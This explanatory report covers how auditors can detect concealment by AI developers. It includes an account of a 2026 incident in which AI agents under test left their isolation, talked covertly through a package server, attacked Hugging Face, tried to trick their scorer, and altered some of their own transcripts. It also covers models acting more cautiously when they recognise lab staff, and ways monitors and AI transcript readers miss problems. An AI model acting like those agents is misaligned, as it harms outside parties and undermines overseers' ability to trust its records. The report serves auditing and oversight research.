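# How auditors of AI companies can detect withheld, manipulated or selectively disclosed information

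## What can an AI company hide from its auditor, and why might an audit miss it?

In an audit of an AI company, a qualified outsider checks whether the company's claims about the safety and security of its systems are true and whether its practices meet a given standard. Unlike ordinary outside testers, auditors have access to non-public information, which may include unreleased models, internal test results and the minutes of the meetings that approved a release. Most of this information comes from the company itself. An auditor can usually check whether a piece of evidence is correct, but finding out whether something is missing is much harder.

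Financial auditors have examined company accounts since the nineteenth century, but a comparable profession for AI is only beginning to form. Developers publish a system card with most new models, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and some let outside organisations test a model before release. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that presses for independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). At the same time he and more than 30 co-authors published a paper on auditing "frontier" AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes that paper's audit scope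 as the most expansive in the existing literature. Brundage and his co-authors want more auditing, so they may be too optimistic about it, but they are frank about how much an auditor can miss.

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document in September 2026 that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

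### The evidence and who supplies it

An auditor can test the model directly, with different levels of access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as its written reasoning. White-box access shows everything, including the weights, which are the numbers set during training. The auditor may also ask for a version without safeguards, because safeguards may block dangerous answers that the model could otherwise give.

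Besides the model, an auditor may examine logs, which are records that a system makes automatically as it runs, such as a list of training jobs or of a model's actions. The log of a single run of a model is called a transcript. The auditor may also read documents, such as risk assessments, release checklists, incident reports and board minutes, and interview staff. Representations are formal statements by the developer that the auditor takes on trust.

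Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort audit evidence into structural, procedural, operational and technical information, from organisation charts and policies to logs and code. Technical information supports better assurance but creates more security risk. They describe this trade-off for audit teams that report to a company's own board, but it applies to external auditors too. A company can share a policy document with little risk, but the document shows only what the company intends to do.

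Almost all of what an auditor sees passes through the developer, including the results of the auditor's own tests, which normally run on the developer's servers. Brundage and his co-authors list cases in which providers changed a model during an evaluation, or swapped in a weaker version when their systems were overloaded, without telling the evaluators. User complaints, published research and insiders who decide to talk provide only limited independent information. Access has also depended on developers' goodwill. According to Brundage and his co-authors, by the start of 2026 the deepest arrangements with outside evaluators had provided only tests through an external interface, some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, versions without safeguards, private confirmations of specific facts and one staff interview.

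Giving an auditor more documents would not necessarily help. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors need access to people above all. If he is right, a developer could hide a record quite well by handing over all the records around it.

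### Three forms of concealment

Concealment covers withholding evidence, manipulating it, and disclosing only a favourable part of it. Some invented cases show how these differ.

An AI company can withhold information, for example by not telling the auditor about a test which found that its new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It can manipulate information, as when an AI agent switches off a monitoring tool during a trial and an engineer deletes those lines from the log before the auditor reads it. It can also disclose information selectively, for example by running one safety test ten times with small changes to the set-up and showing the auditor only the best result.

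Selective disclosure can mislead even when everything disclosed is true. Suppose the model in the last example is unsafe and passes the test by luck one time in five. If the runs are independent, the chance that all ten runs fail is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the developer has an 89% chance of getting at least one genuine pass. If the developer shows only that pass, the auditor can trace it to its log, interview the person who ran the test and confirm each detail, and still be misled about the model's safety.

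The auditor in this case has established that each item of evidence is correct (accuracy) but has learned nothing about whether anything relevant is missing (completeness). An auditor can start checking accuracy from the documents in hand, but checking completeness requires some idea, from another source, of what documents ought to exist. Brundage and his co-authors call this the completeness problem and regard it as very difficult because the acts that matter can leave little evidence. They give the examples of an employee disabling a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

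An auditor doesn't need all of a developer's information, only what is material, meaning important enough to change a reader's conclusion about the developer's safety. The virus test is plainly material, while a lost log from a failed spelling test is not. Many cases are less clear, and AI auditors have less to guide them than accountants, who can set thresholds in money. Brundage et al. note that the field has not agreed how large a change in a system should trigger a new audit. In practice the developer judges materiality first, when it decides what to hand over, and it may leave out something important because it sincerely believes it is trivial.

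### Error, fraud and honest omission

Financial auditors distinguish error, which is unintentional misstatement, from fraud, which is intentional deception. The missing virus test could be either. An executive may have hidden it, or a small team may have run it on an early version of the model and never filed the result. The auditor would see the same gap in the evidence in both cases.

Deliberate deception is harder for an audit to detect than a careless omission. An auditor who examines a fair share of the records has a fair chance of finding a careless gap, because nobody chose where to put it. Someone who deceives on purpose can work out which records the auditor is likely to read, put the gap elsewhere and prepare colleagues for their interviews. Brundage and his co-authors concede that audits in general have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They conclude that an audit regime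 must either state openly that it does not cover some kinds of deception or have unusually deep access and strong penalties.

Auditors can also have reasons not to look hard. Enron, the American energy company whose accounts proved fraudulent, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. An AI auditor depends on the developer for access to the next model as well as for any fee. AVERI takes no cash from frontier developers, though it accepts credits for using their models. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Brundage has said that AVERI took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind.

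An audit can miss a lot even when nobody is hiding anything. A developer runs many models at once, and an auditor may find the flagship product well controlled without having looked at a riskier internal model. Engineers may change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and a company with a well-defended public product may guard its training systems poorly. Brundage and his co-authors call these abstraction errors, meaning wrong conclusions that come from treating a part as if it stood for the whole. The model being tested can also distort the results. According to Krywko, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found in August 2026 that models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI lab employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they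 have recognised the person.

A developer may also have good reasons to withhold information. Model weights and training methods are trade secrets that others may try to steal. Privacy law protects some datasets. A precise account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous if it leaked, and export controls may bar a foreign auditor from seeing certain technology. Competing companies that share an auditor have reason to worry that it will carry confidential information from one to another. Arms control negotiators call this the transparency-security trade-off: the information that would best reassure an outsider is often the riskiest to share.

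An omission does not by itself prove deceit, but it matters a good deal whether the developer declares it. Auditors who know that a document exists but haven't seen it can say so and limit their conclusions accordingly. If they don't know it exists, they will write their conclusions as if the evidence were complete.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can rule out depends on time, access and the assumptions the auditor is willing to make. Brundage et al. propose a scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL), to show readers how far they can rely on a given audit.

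| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What can escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; black-box access, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents, written representations | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need skilled prompting; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
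| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; gray-box access, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across departments | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs and "shadow" systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuous; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; material misrepresentations; undisclosed major training runs, given adequate compute accounting | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware supply chains |
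| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs, shadow systems and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An auditor at AAL-2 can catch cherry-picked results but, according to the paper, assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's own tests. In the ten-run example, a model that passes one time in five has an 80% chance of failing a single rerun and only a 4% chance of passing two in a row, so one or two reruns will probably expose a cherry-picked pass. But the auditor can rerun only the tests that appear in the records, on the model that the developer supplies, and so cannot rerun the virus test that nobody mentioned.

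AAL-2 protects against a basically honest company presenting itself too favourably. At AAL-3 the auditor should find most concealment, but a very sceptical party who expects the developer to exploit every opening would still not rely on the result when the stakes are very high. The paper lists deliberate selective disclosure as detectable only at AAL-4, which it calls infeasible today. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced, so even the stronger of its immediate recommendations depends on the company under audit acting in good faith.

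These entries are the authors' judgements. Nobody has measured how often an auditor at each level catches a planted deception, and the authors describe the levels as preliminary sketches.

They estimated, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two upper levels. They considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and counted among its first examples a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026 if the field invested in protecting developers' secrets and in standard methods. If large investments began soon, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

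The AAL-2 date seems to have slipped, since no published audit appears to carry the label AAL-2 or higher. The nearest thing to an audit at that level is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act without human control. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access well beyond a public interface, covering the companies' most capable internal models and non-public information, including how the companies themselves used those models. However, the assessment covers only four weeks.

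In September, Krywko found that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, does not require access to a developer's code, staff or development process. California passed laws that month on verification organisations and a registry of evaluators. The state's governor also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to set standards for an adequate audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

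Auditors' access may soon improve faster than standards. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) notes that outsiders have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but that chief executives have committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that OpenAI supports, would require such a system by law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Embedding would meet part of what AAL-3 requires. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that the commitments may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't influence decisions. AAL-3 looks unlikely in early 2027 because the conditions for AAL-2 are still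 unmet in late 2026.

### The proposed mechanisms

Brundage and his co-authors address concealment directly in one short passage on access. They write that there should be mechanisms, for the highest levels of assurance, to detect whether a developer has "withheld, manipulated, or selectively disclosed" relevant information, and they name five such mechanisms.

- In compute accounting, an auditor compares the developer's computing capacity with its declared uses, to judge whether there was room for an important model that nobody disclosed.
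- In random sampling, an auditor draws records by chance from the logs, or from the lineage records that show which model grew out of which, so that the developer cannot choose what the auditor reads.
- In a structured comparison, an auditor sets public documents beside internal ones on the same subject and looks for differences.
- Through a protected whistleblowing channel, an employee can report a missing or false record without fear of retaliation.
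- With a whistleblowing bounty, someone pays an insider whose report leads to a confirmed finding or a penalty.

The authors add that an auditor should draw adverse conclusions when a developer refuses access without good reason.

Some of these tools are available below the highest levels. Under the paper's scheme, an auditor at AAL-2 already receives samples of logs, records of computing use and access to whistleblowing channels, while bounties appear only at AAL-4. The passage gives no sample sizes or procedures, and it does not estimate how much concealment any of the five tools would catch.

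## What did the outside investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident show about incomplete evidence?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records. Investigating one incident is a narrower job than auditing a company, but like auditors, the researchers depended on the developer for nearly all their evidence. Their investigation is the best-documented case so far of outsiders finding that a developer's evidence was incomplete and measuring how much was missing.

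### The break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate each one from the internet and from the others. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which peaked between July 11 and 13.

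Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until July 20, after a security alert on July 19. An auditor who had asked OpenAI on July 15 for a list of serious incidents could have received an honest answer that left out the attack on Hugging Face.

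### What OpenAI let the investigators study

On July 29 OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all and published their findings on August 26. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions that the two sides had agreed:

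1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What prompts and instructions did the agents receive?
3. What were the key actions, and in what order did they happen?
4. What was the agents' reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did the agents take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did separate copies of the models collaborate to a significant degree, and how?
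7. Did the nature of the ExploitGym test contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones that METR had published earlier as a model for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out several others on METR's list, so the investigators did not ask whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own inquiry and remedies.

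OpenAI set the period covered by the investigation as June 26 to July 13. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server on the first date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. Confirming that June 26 was the first time was out of scope. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as July 7 to 13, and nearly all of the transcripts date from July 7 or later. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on July 19 they broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure, but both fell outside the agreed dates.

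The investigators took no fee but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in a general way. This allowed them to publish a list of what they had not been asked to examine.

### How the evidence grew over three visits

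OpenAI had planned a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied about 200 more selected transcripts and, late on the final day, a copy of the board with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit the board, and the copy contained more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. In the draft they submitted on August 1, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know enough about how the datasets had been built or how complete they were.

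OpenAI invited the outside investigators back. On August 3 they sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for broader datasets, but offered to continue with the data they had as long as they could clearly describe its limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that it would need substantial extra time to reconstruct the full set.

On their second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators learned that OpenAI had collected the transcripts, by then about 285, by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. This is a sensible way to find the most relevant records quickly, but it does not show what share of the relevant records the search missed.

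The investigators could estimate that share because OpenAI had collected two sets of records in different ways. The messages came from a copy of the server, and the transcripts came from the logs of individual agents. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board should have been traceable to one of them. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack, traced 25% of them, and put the true share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches.

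In the version they submitted on August 7, before OpenAI's larger test, the investigators wrote that their transcripts contained only a minority of the attack-related activity and that they could be missing important events. On August 12, OpenAI sent them its own estimate and invited them a third time.

For the third visit, on August 15 and 16, OpenAI used a simpler rule for choosing transcripts. It supplied the 1,196 from July 7 to 13 that matched a search for the address of the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300, all of which included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random. This time they found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the agent probably responsible for six more, leaving one message whose author they could not identify.

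The larger set changed some of their findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They had also misread PHASEONE, which recurs in the messages, as a stage in one of the agents' projects. It turned out to be part of an agent's name, and usually meant an agent that directed much of the others' work. The investigators learned only on the third visit that, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had altered a small part.

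None of this suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead. Its staff were still working out what had happened, and a search for signs of intrusion would naturally find the agents that had intruded. But the investigators would have had the same 285 transcripts if OpenAI had been hiding something, and without the copy of the message board they would have struggled to show that most of the activity was missing. They had no power to demand the rest and could only report the gap. The prospect of an independent report with so much missing may well have encouraged OpenAI to provide the missing evidence.

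### What was still missing

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents in their final dataset account for well over 95% of the message board's activity, but that the transcripts capture only a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts stop early, and others are missing stretches that were lost when an agent's working environment reset.

This estimate has a weakness because OpenAI selected most of the final transcripts by searching for the main message board, and the investigators tested the selection with messages from the same board. An agent that took part in the attack without using that board could be missing from the transcripts, and the test would not reveal it. Agents did use other channels, including other parts of the same server and outside services, but OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of their unsanctioned communication through the server. Wijk and colleagues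 say this fits their understanding but that they did not investigate it carefully. Their own scans suggest that only a small minority of communication took place outside the server.

The investigators also could not fully verify the copy of the board. OpenAI made it on July 20, a day after agents had obtained administrator rights that probably let them delete or edit messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages earlier in July but saw none succeed, and they think it unlikely that the copy had been materially changed. But they had no transcripts from July 19, when changing the messages would have been easiest.

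For the first ten days of the agreed period, the investigators saw only one transcript, from June 26, and no activity on the board between then and July 6. OpenAI attested (formally confirmed) that they were missing no critical steps from those days.

The investigators could not query the internal research model that drove about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers had no access either. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it meant the investigators could only read records of what the model had done. They could not, for example, run it again on a solvable task to see whether it would still attack an outside company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside experts in such cases to be able to run the models involved and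 analyse their training data. METR's staff could do neither at OpenAI. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, though they could request datasets and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

### Evidence that nobody had time to read

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so three people could not have read 1,300 of them in six days. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's publicly available model. OpenAI raised the agents' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. Other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident.

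The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators found hard to check. One agent left out a large amount of data when drawing an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and given it an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too concerning, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

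Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but say they are not confident they would have caught it if it had lied. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. They also think they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without the model, which seems right given the volume of text.

Some of the evidence went unused even after the agents had processed it. The investigators ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. They did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of these searches, including the one for agents evading automated security. They had all the records without knowing everything in them, which was Maurice Chiodo's point about the auditor with a million documents.

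### Redactions and judgement calls

The private version of the report sent to OpenAI contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to thirty, citing its intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, details of how it had trained and used the internal model, and much of the material on how often the agents' environments had reset. According to a statement at the start of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

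The investigators calculated that resets had erased the evidence from 7.5% of the time agents spent running after they found the message board. They believe the share of activity lost was lower, around 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers cannot check them. The lower figure is probably about right, because it agrees with the test on 100 messages.

OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators revised the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future serious incidents. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

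In the same footnote, the investigators call OpenAI "very forthcoming", and elsewhere they call the exercise an excellent precedent. Much of this praise is deserved. OpenAI brought in outsiders while its own inquiry was still under way, handed over more than a thousand transcripts that it attested were unredacted, confirmed with its own larger test that its earlier selection was inadequate, and then replaced that selection. But the investigators do not say which judgement calls they made differently, so readers cannot tell how a group with no interest in being invited back would have worded the report. The investigators were candid to disclose that interest, which another auditor could easily have kept quiet about.

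### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. It drew partly on the outside investigation, but the investigators did not see the report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit. OpenAI's report is 38 pages long and the investigators' is 91, and the two cover rather different topics.

| Subject | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Events before July | One transcript from June 26 | Files and messages from April onwards, and early warnings |
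| The agents' own words | Thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, paraphrases, many messages | One message from May and a hypothetical example |
| The attack on Hugging Face | How the agents organised themselves and why they joined | How the agents got in and what they reached, including four private code repositories |
| OpenAI's own systems after July 13 | Out of scope | The break-in of July 19 and the response |
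| Causes in training | Out of scope | Cheating and unauthorised probing that increased during training runs |
| Completeness of the evidence | Tests, estimates and known gaps | No comparable account |
| Remedies | Out of scope | A plan covering security, monitoring, training and incident response |

The most serious thing missing from the outside investigators' report is the early warnings, which readers know about because OpenAI chose to disclose them. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June 27 alert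 fell within the dates the investigators covered, but their questions did not include how well OpenAI responded, and they do not mention it.

Forlini notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents, any code, and the messages its staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Wijk and colleagues print many messages and describe the agents' instructions, but they do not reproduce the prompt either, although the second of their seven questions asked about it.

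The two reports are hard to reconcile on some points, including why the agents attacked. OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. The investigators think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they already had. An analysis agent classified 100 of the attackers by primary motive, and put about 60% down as seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had no time to check these classifications in detail, and many agents had both aims. But the investigators' explanation fits better with the fact that the agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours of setting up the board.

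The reports also differ on tampering. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see, but the investigators found alterations in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be correct if the logs and transcripts are separate records, but OpenAI does not explain how they are related.

The messages from before July 7 present a similar puzzle. OpenAI told the investigators that switching to a new package server on July 6 had erased everything on the old message board. But OpenAI says in its own report that it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5. It also quotes a message from May and dates others to June. Perhaps the new server started empty while OpenAI kept a copy of the old one. If so, at least some of the earlier messages still existed while the investigators were on site, but they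 saw only what appeared in the single transcript from June 26.

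## How many logs must an auditor sample, and how should they be chosen?

The July investigators learned most about the gaps in their evidence by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages. An auditor of a whole company needs to use the same technique on a larger scale. A developer's logs can contain millions of records, and many transcripts from the July incident were millions of tokens long, so the auditor has to read a sample and judge the rest by it. The sample size is fairly easy to calculate, but who picks the records and how often the readers miss a problem matter just as much.

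### The chance of finding at least one bad record

Call a record bad if it shows something the auditor is looking for, such as an agent evading a monitoring tool or a release approved without the required signature. Let p be the share of bad records in the logs, and suppose the auditor draws n records at random. Each draw misses with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad record is

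1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one bad record, an auditor needs a random sample of n records large enough that (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, where p is the share of records that are bad. This gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or 299 records if 1% are bad and 2,995 if 0.1% are. The required sample is approximately 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Conversely, an auditor who reads 300 random records and finds nothing bad can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%.

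The formula assumes that the reader recognises every bad record. If the reader recognises only a share s of them, known as the reader's sensitivity, p in the formula becomes s × p, the share of all records that the reader will catch. A reader who recognises half the bad records must read 598 records when 1% are bad, twice as many as a perfect reader.

The formula also ignores the total number of records, which is reasonable for large logs but overstates the work for small ones, where each record read leaves noticeably fewer unread. If k of N records are bad and the auditor never draws the same one twice, the exact chance of finding at least one is

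1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n records from N. With a perfect reader and 1% of the records bad, it gives these sample sizes:

| Records in the logs | Bad records | Records to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 299 |

The top row shows that random sampling is a poor way to find a single bad record, because the chance of finding it equals the share of the logs that the auditor reads. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) calculates that an auditor who reads a tenth of the records has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one of fifty bad records, but only a 10% chance of finding the bad record if there is just one. An undisclosed test showing that a model can help a novice grow a virus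 might be one record among a million, so an auditor would find it in a random sample only by luck.

Sampling works much better when the behaviour is widespread. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running attacked Hugging Face. If the total was 30,000, the attackers made up 2.3%, and a random sample of 127 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one from an attacker. An auditor who had that sample on July 13, and whose transcript readers could recognise the attack, could have known about it a week before OpenAI did.

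### Drawing the sample

A developer that knows which records the auditor will read can alter them beforehand. The developer therefore has to commit to the contents of its records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will select. It can do this by giving the auditor a hash of each record, a short string calculated from the record's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so the auditor can later check that a record hasn't changed. If the developer adds a secret random string to each record before hashing it, the hashes reveal nothing about the contents.

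Karamuk and colleagues turn this into a protocol called NoCherry. The data holder signs its list of hashes and registers it with several independent servers. A public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publishes a new random number every three seconds, then supplies the number that determines the sample. Nobody could have predicted that number when the holder signed the list, and anyone can use it to recompute which records were selected. Any selected record that the holder does not produce counts as a failure. The researchers have tested NoCherry only on their own machines, but an auditor on the developer's premises could get much the same protection by collecting the hashes and then rolling dice in front of witnesses to choose the records.

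The developer must also get only one draw of the sample. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are bad and the auditor reads 100. A developer that accepts the first draw escapes detection with probability 0.35. If it can secretly register five versions of the list, perhaps with the records in a different order, and show the auditor only the most favorable result, that probability rises to 0.88, according to Karamuk and colleagues. They propose agreeing on a name for the audit beforehand and having the servers accept only one list under that name. A developer that abandons a draw fails the audit.

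Timing matters when the auditor checks work still in progress. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which covers customers checking training bought from an outside provider, warns that early checks can leak information about how often the customer samples and which parts it favours. The leak disappears if the provider commits to all the records before the customer selects any.

A matching hash shows that a record has not changed since the developer sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. To address this in outsourced training, *ReplayAudit* (2026) has the auditor rerun randomly chosen steps from the sealed records and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes the same kind of rerun to check that a country ran the computations it declared. It also describes how a cheat could join segments of different training runs and present them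 as one. Random reruns would probably miss this because only the joins would look wrong, and there are very few of them. An auditor who suspects it should look for the joins directly.

The auditor should then fetch the selected records from the system that wrote them, or watch the developer's staff do it, and compare them with the hashes. For a training job, the auditor can open its entry in the scheduling software. A folder exported by an engineer is weaker evidence, because the export may have unintentionally dropped records or fields. All of this protects the process of sampling from the developer's sealed list, but the auditor needs separate tests to check whether the list is complete.

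### How much do the readers miss?

AI models will do much of the reading in a large audit, as they did in the July investigation, and researchers have begun to measure how much the models miss.

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, planned their samples with the formula above. To rule out problems in 5% or more of transcripts, they calculated that they needed about 75 transcripts if people read them and caught 80% of the problems, or about 120 if an AI model read them and caught 50%. They then used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for four kinds of flaw in transcripts of AI agents taking tests, and had people check a sample of the results.

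| Flaw in the test | Share caught by GPT-5.4 | Share caught by Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 70% | 42% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 44% |
| The required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% |
| A tool the agent needed was broken | 74% | 17% |

Assuming a 50% catch rate is about right for the average of these figures but badly wrong for some of them. If 1% of transcripts contain a problem, a reader that catches 93% of problems needs 321 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one, while a reader that catches 17% needs 1,761. The true catch rates may be lower still, because the people checking could see what the models had flagged and may have missed some of the same problems.

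GPT-5.4 also raised false alarms, wrongly flagging 16% of the clean transcripts when it looked for agents that could access the answer. In a sample of 1,000 transcripts with 10 bad ones, such a reader would flag about 7 bad transcripts and 158 clean ones, and people would have to check all 165. An auditor who knows both error rates can estimate the true share of bad transcripts without checking every flag, by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share flagged and dividing by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. If this reader flagged 21% of a sample, the estimate would be (0.21 − 0.16) / (0.70 − 0.16), or about 9%.

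The correction is useless when the reader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with a second AI model judging its conversations. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated check marked none as failed, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the judging model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read its notes or scores. An auditor therefore has to test every step from the transcript to the person who acts on a flag.

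Agreement between two AI readers is weak evidence that they have judged a difficult log correctly. The two models that judged agents' cheating for *BAITBENCH* (2026) agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a small set of deliberately difficult cases that people had also labelled, the models agreed with each other 23 times, and in five of those the human label was different. The overall error rate is probably lower. AI judges also struggle to follow everything an agent did through a long log, which auditors will often need to do. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found this when it compared AI judges with three human annotators on 200 randomly chosen runs of coding agents, though the judges did well on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had damaged its working environment.

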